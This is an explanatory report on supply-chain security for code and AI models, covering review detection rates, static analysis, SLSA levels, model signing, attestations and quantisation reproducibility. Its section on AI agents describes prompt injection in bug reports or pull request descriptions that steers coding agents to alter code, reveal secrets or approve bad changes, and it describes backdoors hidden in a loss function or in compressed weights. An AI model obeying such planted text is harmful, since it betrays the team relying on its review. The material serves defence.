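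A high detection rate is of little use if the reviewer also objects to harmless changes, or objects to harmful ones for the wrong reason. A developer who is warned about the wrong line may fix that line and merge the attack. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) tests whether an AI reviewer identifies the actual vulnerability, using 89 malicious pull requests and 50 harmless ones. Its reviewer, PRGuard, also examined old pull requests from real projects and found twelve undisclosed vulnerabilities, each confirmed with a working demonstration. People presumably had a chance to find these when the changes were merged, so AI review can add to human review even though it misses a lot.

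### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer at the shop catches 40% of harmful changes. If two reviewers work independently, a harmful change gets through only when both miss it, so together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 64%

If each reviewer independently catches 40% of harmful changes, two reviewers catch 64% and three catch 78%. But reviewers tend to find the same changes easy or hard, which reduces the benefit of adding more. Suppose half of the harmful changes are obvious and each reviewer catches 70% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 10%. Each reviewer still catches 40% on average. If their misses are independent within each group, two reviewers catch 91% of the obvious changes and 19% of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. If both reviewers missed exactly the same changes, the figure would stay at 40%.

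The shop would therefore gain more from a second reviewer with different knowledge. For example, one reviewer might understand the training code and the other the refund policy. Adding an AI reviewer that catches 55% to one human reviewer would raise the total to 73%, if the AI's misses were independent of the human's.

Code review catches nothing if an attacker has taken over both reviewers' accounts, because the attacker approves the change twice and no honest person reads it. The LiteLLM attacker obtained two engineers' tokens, which was enough to start and approve a release.

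Repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful change will get past even honest reviewers. At a 64% detection rate, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 74% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.64³). In practice, a team that catches one attempt will look harder at the next, as the kernel developers did. The attempts are closer to independent if each comes from a new account and the team treats rejected changes as ordinary mistakes.

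### What static analysis can find

A static analysis tool applies the same rules to the last file as to the first. Most tools use two methods.

With pattern matching, the tool breaks the code down into its grammatical parts and searches for combinations that its rules describe. Suppose a member of the shop's team writes

`model = pickle.load(file)`

A rule can flag every call to this unsafe function, whatever the variables are called.

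A tool that uses data tracing, also called taint analysis, looks for routes through the program by which data from outsiders can reach a dangerous operation. If the shop had a web page for uploading models, the tool would mark the uploaded file as untrusted. It would trace the file through the functions that save it, look up its location and open it with `pickle.load`, then report the whole route. Pattern matching alone would flag the `pickle.load` call but couldn't show that outsiders can reach it. If the program rejects files whose hashes are not on an approved list, the team can tell the tool to treat files that pass this check as safe.

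Now suppose the change is to the loss function:

`loss = reply_loss + 0.2 * extra_loss`

The line only adds two numbers, which isn't dangerous in itself, and no outsider's data reaches a forbidden operation. The same line could train the model to avoid rude replies or to approve refunds whenever a message contains a secret phrase. Even if the tool examined how the program computes `extra_loss`, it would find ordinary training code. To flag the change as harmful, the tool would need a description of what the shop wants the model to do, and general rules don't include one.

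A team can write a narrower rule that flags every change to the loss function, whether or not it is harmful, and requires approval from someone who understands the training code.

By Rice's theorem, no program can always decide correctly whether any given program has a particular behaviour. Every general static analysis tool must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes fail to reach an answer, and its designers choose how to balance these failures.

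That balance varies widely between tasks, so a single detection rate for static analysis would mean little. The secret scanner with the highest detection rate in Basak, Cox and colleagues' comparison raised more false alarms than true ones, and the static scanners for model files did far worse on ordinary uploads. The kernel developers had a similar experience with Pakki's tool, and Pakki himself said its "sensitivity is obviously not great".

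False alarms would outnumber true ones at the shop too. Suppose it merges 1,000 changes a year, two of them harmful, and a tool catches half of the harmful changes and flags 5% of the others. The tool would raise one true alarm and about 50 false ones a year. The team could manage roughly one alarm a week, but at ten times the false-alarm rate, people would probably stop reading them.

As with push blocking, the team should block merges automatically only for rules that are nearly always right, such as a ban on unsafe loading calls. It can show reviewers the other warnings as advice.

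### Approvals that attackers forge or bypass

On 28 March 2021, somebody used compromised credentials to push two malicious commits to the main repository of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) recounts that the commits carried the names of two real maintainers and contained a backdoor disguised as typo corrections. Access controls had failed to stop the push, but other maintainers caught the backdoor in a later review, before the next official release. The same study examines a later incident, ForceMemo, which involved 62 malicious commits under false names in 40 repositories.

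Signed commits make this kind of forgery harder. The developer's computer signs each commit with a private key, and the hosting service checks the signature against a public key it already holds for that developer. Branch protection can refuse unsigned commits. If the private key is on a separate device, an attacker with only a stolen password can't produce a valid signature. But a signature only identifies the key, so it doesn't help a reviewer judge the code. The XZ Utils attacker could have signed all eight malicious commits with a genuine key.

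The stylometric study trains a model on each developer's past code to flag commits that don't match their usual style. This requires a fair amount of code from each developer, and only 28 of the 62 ForceMemo commits were under the names of developers with enough. The rarity of malicious commits is a problem here too. Only two of the 26,680 commits in the PHP test were malicious, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 267 false alarms.

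Branch protection enforces review because the hosting service applies the rules, rather than the developer's computer, but the LiteLLM attacker overrode it with an owner's token. The Source Track of the industry framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well an organisation controls changes to its source. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each including the ones below it. A separate Build Track covers what happens after the source stage.

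| Level | Main requirement | Effect on a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use version control | The team can compare versions |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record how each revision came about | The team can trace the change to an account |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's chosen rules continuously | The service blocks changes that break those rules |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | One person, or one stolen account, can't make the change alone |

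At Level 4, an author the organisation trusts can count as one of the two people. The shop's rule of one approval from a colleague would then be enough for its own team's changes, but a stranger's change would need two trusted reviewers. The approval must apply to the final version, so an author can't get a harmless change approved and then add to it before the merge.

Administrators can still override the rules, but SLSA makes this harder to hide by requiring the hosting service to record which rules were in force for each revision. If the shop's administrator turned off the review requirement, pushed a change and turned it back on, continuous enforcement would restart from a later revision, and anyone who checked the record could see the gap. This protects users only if they check the record and the administrator can't edit it.

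An organisation can also reach Level 4 with poor reviews. The framework recommends that reviewers consider security but has no way to measure whether they did. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines after ten seconds still meets the requirement.

### AI agents as authors, reviewers and targets

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and its security record is mixed. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks. It also cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub, in which Python did worst, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. The two figures measure different things, and the second leaves out weaknesses the analysis couldn't detect. Neither necessarily applies to the newest models. The same paper describes how developers tend to trust AI-written code too much and skip critical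 review.

The volume of code may be a bigger problem than its quality. Suppose a five-person team writes 600 lines a day and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Review takes two hours a day. If coding agents raise the output to 9,000 lines a day, review takes 30 of the roughly 40 hours the team works each day. The team must then merge less, read less carefully or leave some of the reading to AI.

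Leaving all review to AI would make it less independent. If the same model writes and reviews a change, a misunderstanding that caused a fault may also cause the review to miss it. Using a different model would help, but two models trained on much the same public code could still miss the same faults. The shop could reserve its human reviewers for changes where a mistake would do the most damage, such as those to the loss function, the data list, the release job and the cap on refunds, and let AI do more of the review elsewhere. An attacker might then try to do harm through a file that gets less human review, so the team would have to choose those files carefully.

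SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count towards Level 4. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person rule, provided that no person acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. This exemption suits a simple program that updates version numbers, but it suits a coding agent badly because text written by a single outsider can influence what the agent does. A developer who submits an agent's work from a personal account also counts as its author, so a change can meet the two-person rule even if the colleague who approves it is the only person who has read it.

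AI could also make attacks like the one on XZ Utils easier. That attacker spent two years earning trust, largely through routine work, and Przymus and Durieux expect language models to automate much of that work. They suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool that made them, so that people can't build a reputation on work they didn't do.

Coding agents are targets too, because they read code comments, documentation, bug reports and pull request descriptions, some of which come from strangers. A stranger could use prompt injection in this text to make the agent alter unrelated code, reveal a secret or approve a bad change. A persuasive description may be enough to mislead the agent, even without a hidden instruction. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, SEVRA-Bench, that pairs harmful changes with descriptions meant to mislead AI reviewers.

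Repository controls cover instructions planted in files, but not those planted in bug reports or pull request descriptions, because those create no commit. Many teams keep a file of standing instructions for their coding agents, and a change to that file should get the same review as a change to a system prompt.

The shop can't rely on its agent to ignore every planted instruction, so it should let the agent's account read the code and open pull requests, but not merge them, change branch protection or read the key to customers' conversations. LiteLLM's agents had none of these limits.

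## Signing and provenance for models and datasets

Even a careful review protects users only if they receive what the reviewers approved. A team could approve a training script, and someone could later replace the resulting weights in storage. A digital signature lets whoever loads the weights detect the replacement. Showing that a model came from the reviewed script and data is harder, and no signature can show that the model is safe.

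### How a publisher signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the process has five steps:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model.
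2. It writes the files' names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result in a separate file beside the model.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

One signature covers all the files, which can include weights, configuration and datasets. A publisher can also sign without Sigstore by using a long-lived private key, but an attacker could steal that key.

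Sigstore avoids permanent keys, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains. The publisher logs in with an existing account, or an automated job proves its identity through GitHub. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. Users don't have to collect publishers' public keys, because they can check the identity in the certificate and the entry in the log.

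### What happens when one file changes

Suppose the shop's base model has three files, and someone who has broken into the hosting site adds a sentence to the chat template. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Configuration | 42b0… | 42b0… |
| Chat template | 9f3d… | e805… |

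The shop's program finds the mismatch and rejects the whole model, even though the 14 gigabytes of weights are unchanged. If the attacker also changes the hash in the manifest from 9f3d to e805, the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest.

The attacker could sign the new manifest with another account. That signature would be valid, so the shop's program must check that the signer is the publisher. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected identity and the login service behind it as input from the user. The attacker could also delete the signature, so the program must refuse unsigned models. The attacker could then keep the shop's model from starting, but that is usually better than running an altered one.

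Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker could also substitute an earlier version of the model, or a different model from the same publisher, either of which would carry a genuine signature. The shop can prevent this by recording the manifest's hash in its dependency list, or at least by checking the model's name and version.

Signing does not protect files that the publisher left out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that succeeds when publishers sign only some files, such as the weights. Signing every file and checking them all when the model runs would stop the attack, but publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this.

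### What signatures and attestations can show

People sometimes call a signed model "trusted", which runs together four different claims.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The files haven't changed since somebody signed them | Signature and matching hashes |
| A particular person or organisation signed them | Signature and a check of the signer's identity |
| They were built from a stated source | Attestation from the service that built them |
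| They are safe | Neither a signature nor an attestation |

The accounts that published malicious models on Hugging Face in November 2026 could have signed them. Every signature check would have passed, because users would have received exactly the files the attackers made. A signature is also valid on weights that contain a backdoor, and scanners can't reliably find backdoors.

For the claim about the source, a build service can issue an attestation. The most common format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, which lists files and their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. For the shop's fine-tuned model, the main parts could be:

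- Subject: the fine-tuned weights, hash b61a…
- Type of claim: build provenance
- Predicate: the shop's training job made these weights from commit 5d20…, data list a94f… and base model 7c1e…

The build service signs the statement. The statement contains the weights' hash, so nobody can pass it off as evidence about another model. Enyedi notes that for ordinary software, the predicate also covers the build instructions, settings and dependencies.

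An attestation is only as reliable as the system that issues it. SLSA, whose Source Track grades the handling of source code, therefore has a separate Build Track. SLSA's *Build* defines these levels:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
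| 3 | The build service is hardened | Against tampering during the build |

At Level 1, an engineer at the shop could write the record by hand and make a mistake or lie. At Level 2, the build service writes and signs the record, so someone who later replaces the weights would need the service's signature to produce a matching one. Level 3 makes it harder to interfere with the build, for example by keeping the signing key away from the scripts the build runs. Even at Level 3, the record doesn't show that the reviewed script was harmless.

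### Why training is harder to attest than compiling

For much ordinary software, users can check the build service's output themselves by compiling the same source code in the same environment and confirming that they get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system, were identical when rebuilt.

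Training usually can't be checked this way. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that the order in which graphics processors (GPUs) perform operations can vary between runs. Order affects the result because computers round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over millions of training steps, such differences grow until two runs of the same script produce different weights. Getting a different hash after retraining the shop's model would therefore not be evidence of tampering.

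A team can make training runs more repeatable by fixing the random numbers and using operations that always add in the same order, though this usually slows training. An outsider repeating the run would still need matching hardware and software and, for a large base model, an amount of money that few organisations have.

Provenance is also difficult to record because a model can have many ancestors. The shop's model was built from a base model and forty data files. If the team also trained it on a larger model's answers, the larger model would be another parent. Some developers make a new model by averaging the weights of several others, and all of them are its parents.

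Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent this kind of ancestry. That seems too strong, because a provenance record can list the hashes of many inputs. Getting a reliable record for each input is harder. If a model has five parents, and each independently has an 80% chance of having a complete record, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8⁵), and the parents' own parents need records too. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that there is still no efficient way to tie attestations about training data cryptographically to the models that developers derive from it.

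For now, users mostly have to trust whoever attests to the training run. An attacker who controls the training machines could poison the model and still obtain a valid attestation. To reduce how much users must take on trust, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that outsiders repeat the steps that always give the same result, such as preprocessing, and compare hashes, so that only the training itself would need an attestation. They also discuss checking whether repeated runs are statistically similar and using special hardware to attest to a run, but neither method is ready for the largest models.

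### Models compressed after signing

Cesarano and Monperrus include quantisation among the steps that outsiders could repeat exactly. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the shop's 14-gigabyte model would shrink to about 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops.

Compressing a model changes the file's hash, so the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the compressed version. Often someone other than the publisher does the compression. That person can sign the new file, but their signature wouldn't show that they made no other changes to the model. To check that, someone would have to repeat the compression and compare the results.

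Liu and Tsai checked whether this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression under a fully documented procedure. This result was partly inevitable, because the GGUF format has no field for the compression program's build settings. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198 models (75%).

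They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories, all containing Qwen models from one publisher.

| Information used | Type of processor | Files reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and published files | x86 (most servers) | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing settings | x86 | 7 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing settings | ARM (many newer laptops) | 5 of 8 |

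One missing setting was the precision of each part of the model. The publisher had labelled some files as 4-bit but stored certain parts at higher precision. The other missing setting was how the program rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. For example, if a computer keeps two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 is 0.09 when it rounds only at the end, but 0.1 when it first rounds 1.69 to 1.7. Such differences can change the stored weights.

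In a separate test, turning off the combined calculation made the results for every compression type identical on both kinds of processor. It raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai recommend turning it off by default in llama.cpp, the program that creates most of these files, but its developers had not done so by September 2026.

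The calibration data, which the program uses to identify the weights that matter most, has to come from the publisher. Liu and Tsai recalculated it for one model from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights when used.

Accepting small differences like these can let tampering go undetected. Liu and Tsai calculated that an attacker could hide about two million small random changes among the 1.1 billion compressed weights of one model without exceeding the variation between untampered copies. They also changed the weights for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests flagged the change. An exact comparison would have caught it, but would miss an original model designed to misbehave only after compression.

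Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of everything they used, including the original weights, calibration data and build settings. Independent people would repeat the process and record their results in a public log. This is still a proposal, tested on only a few models. For now, the shop can compress the signed original in its own release job instead of relying on a stranger's compressed file.

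### How long it takes to check large files

Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but hashing the files takes longer because the computer has to read all of them. Kliukovkin timed the hashing of a 140-gigabyte model that took 37 minutes to download. Hashing it after the download added 53%, about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from the disk again. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, so speed is a poor reason to skip the check on a download.

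Checking a model at download doesn't detect changes someone makes later in the organization's own storage. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that checks models as they load into a GPU's memory. It divides the weights into small blocks, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains.

Using the hash function SHA-3, Sentry hashed models on a GPU up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor. The gain on the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times with the more common SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up. The largest model tested had only 1.6 billion weights, less than a quarter as many as the shop's, so the results don't show how well Sentry would handle the biggest models now in use.

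Datasets need a different method because training programs shuffle them and often mix several sources. Sentry adds up the hashes of the individual examples:

H(dataset) = h(*x*₁) + h(*x*₂) + … + h(*x*ₙ) (mod *q*)

Here h(*x*) is an example's hash and *q* is a fixed number that keeps the total short. The total is the same whatever order the hashes are added in. If a customer asked the shop to delete a conversation, the team could subtract that conversation's hash and sign the new total, without hashing the other conversations again. Sentry also keeps a separate total for each source, so it can check each provider's signature on a mixed dataset. Increasing the number of sources from 1 to 128 added only 15% to the time.

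This design has two drawbacks for training. The program can't check the total until it has read the whole dataset, so a model may already have trained on altered examples when the check fails, and the team would have to discard the model. The check also can't detect an attack that plants a backdoor by putting clean examples in a particular order.

### Checking the evidence before using a model

Signatures and attestations have no effect unless something checks them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every model would pass through before a team trains or deploys it.

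The gate would check for two sets of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, dependencies, settings and hardware used to produce a model. Release claims cover the model's file format, any bundled code, security scan results and the permissions it needs, such as network access. The gate would then allow the model, block it or quarantine it for a person to examine.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the team has a tool for test-loading models in isolation and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

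The paper reports no measurements, but Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on known malicious models and measure how much work the quarantine creates for people. Whether the idea is practical may depend on that workload, since a gate that requires signed evidence would currently quarantine nearly every model on a public site.

### Who signs models and who checks

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. A few large publishers have adopted the approach. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs models in its Granite family but describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated OpenSSF Model Signing.

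Users still mostly have to check model signatures themselves. NVIDIA and IBM tell them to install a separate tool and run a command, so people who just download and load a model may never check its signature. KServe, a widely used program for running models on servers, doesn't verify the models it downloads from ordinary cloud storage or Hugging Face. Kliukovkin has proposed adding hash and signature checks, but KServe's developers were still reviewing the design in July 2026.

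The best measurements of how many publishers sign are from 2023. Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites for conventional software in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*.

| Site | What publishers sign | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Images | 1.0% | 100% |
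| PyPI (Python packages) | Packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, only 296 of about 2 million commits, or roughly one in 6,800, had a valid signature. Each signature covered a single change, so the next commit to the same model could be unsigned. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion public code commits, though its count was not limited to one year.

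The Hugging Face figures predate OMS and don't count signatures on complete models, so the share of signed models may be higher now. No newer count seems to exist. The comparison suggests that a site could raise the share by requiring signatures, as only Maven Central did among the four, or by providing its own signing tool, as Docker Hub did. Every signature on Docker Hub was valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no sign that publicity about major attacks increased signing. If that also holds for models, a requirement from Hugging Face would probably increase signing more than another well-publicised incident would.

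### When attackers control the signing pipeline

One objection to signing is that it fails in the most serious attacks. An attacker who takes over a publisher's release pipeline can use it to sign harmful files, as happened with LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0. Users who checked only the signature would have trusted the release more than they should have.

The objection holds for that attack, but many attackers can replace files without being able to sign as the publisher, for example by breaking into a model-sharing site, a company's cloud storage or a network connection. If users reject files without the right signature, these attackers have to compromise the publisher too.

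A user's program can sometimes detect a hijacked pipeline by checking that a build's attestation names the expected source repository. If the attestation records the repository from which the job fetched its code, the program can reject a build from a lookalike repository. The program would not detect the switch if the attestation named only the repository containing the release job, and an attacker who controls the build service could falsify either kind of attestation.

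Signatures also help after an attack. Suppose a publisher signed ten models in October and later learns that an attacker had access from the 10th to the 21st. If three of the signatures in the public log date from that period, the publisher can tell users to reject the hashes of those three models and keep the other seven. A publisher that monitors the log can also spot a signature it didn't make, perhaps before many people have downloaded the file.

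Revocation needs some planning, however. A publisher with a permanent key can tell users to stop trusting that key, though this may also invalidate signatures on good models. With Sigstore, the temporary key has usually expired by the time anyone discovers the attack, and the signature on the harmful model remains valid. Users' programs therefore need to check a regularly updated list of rejected hashes each time they load a model, because a model that passed when it was downloaded may be added to the list later.
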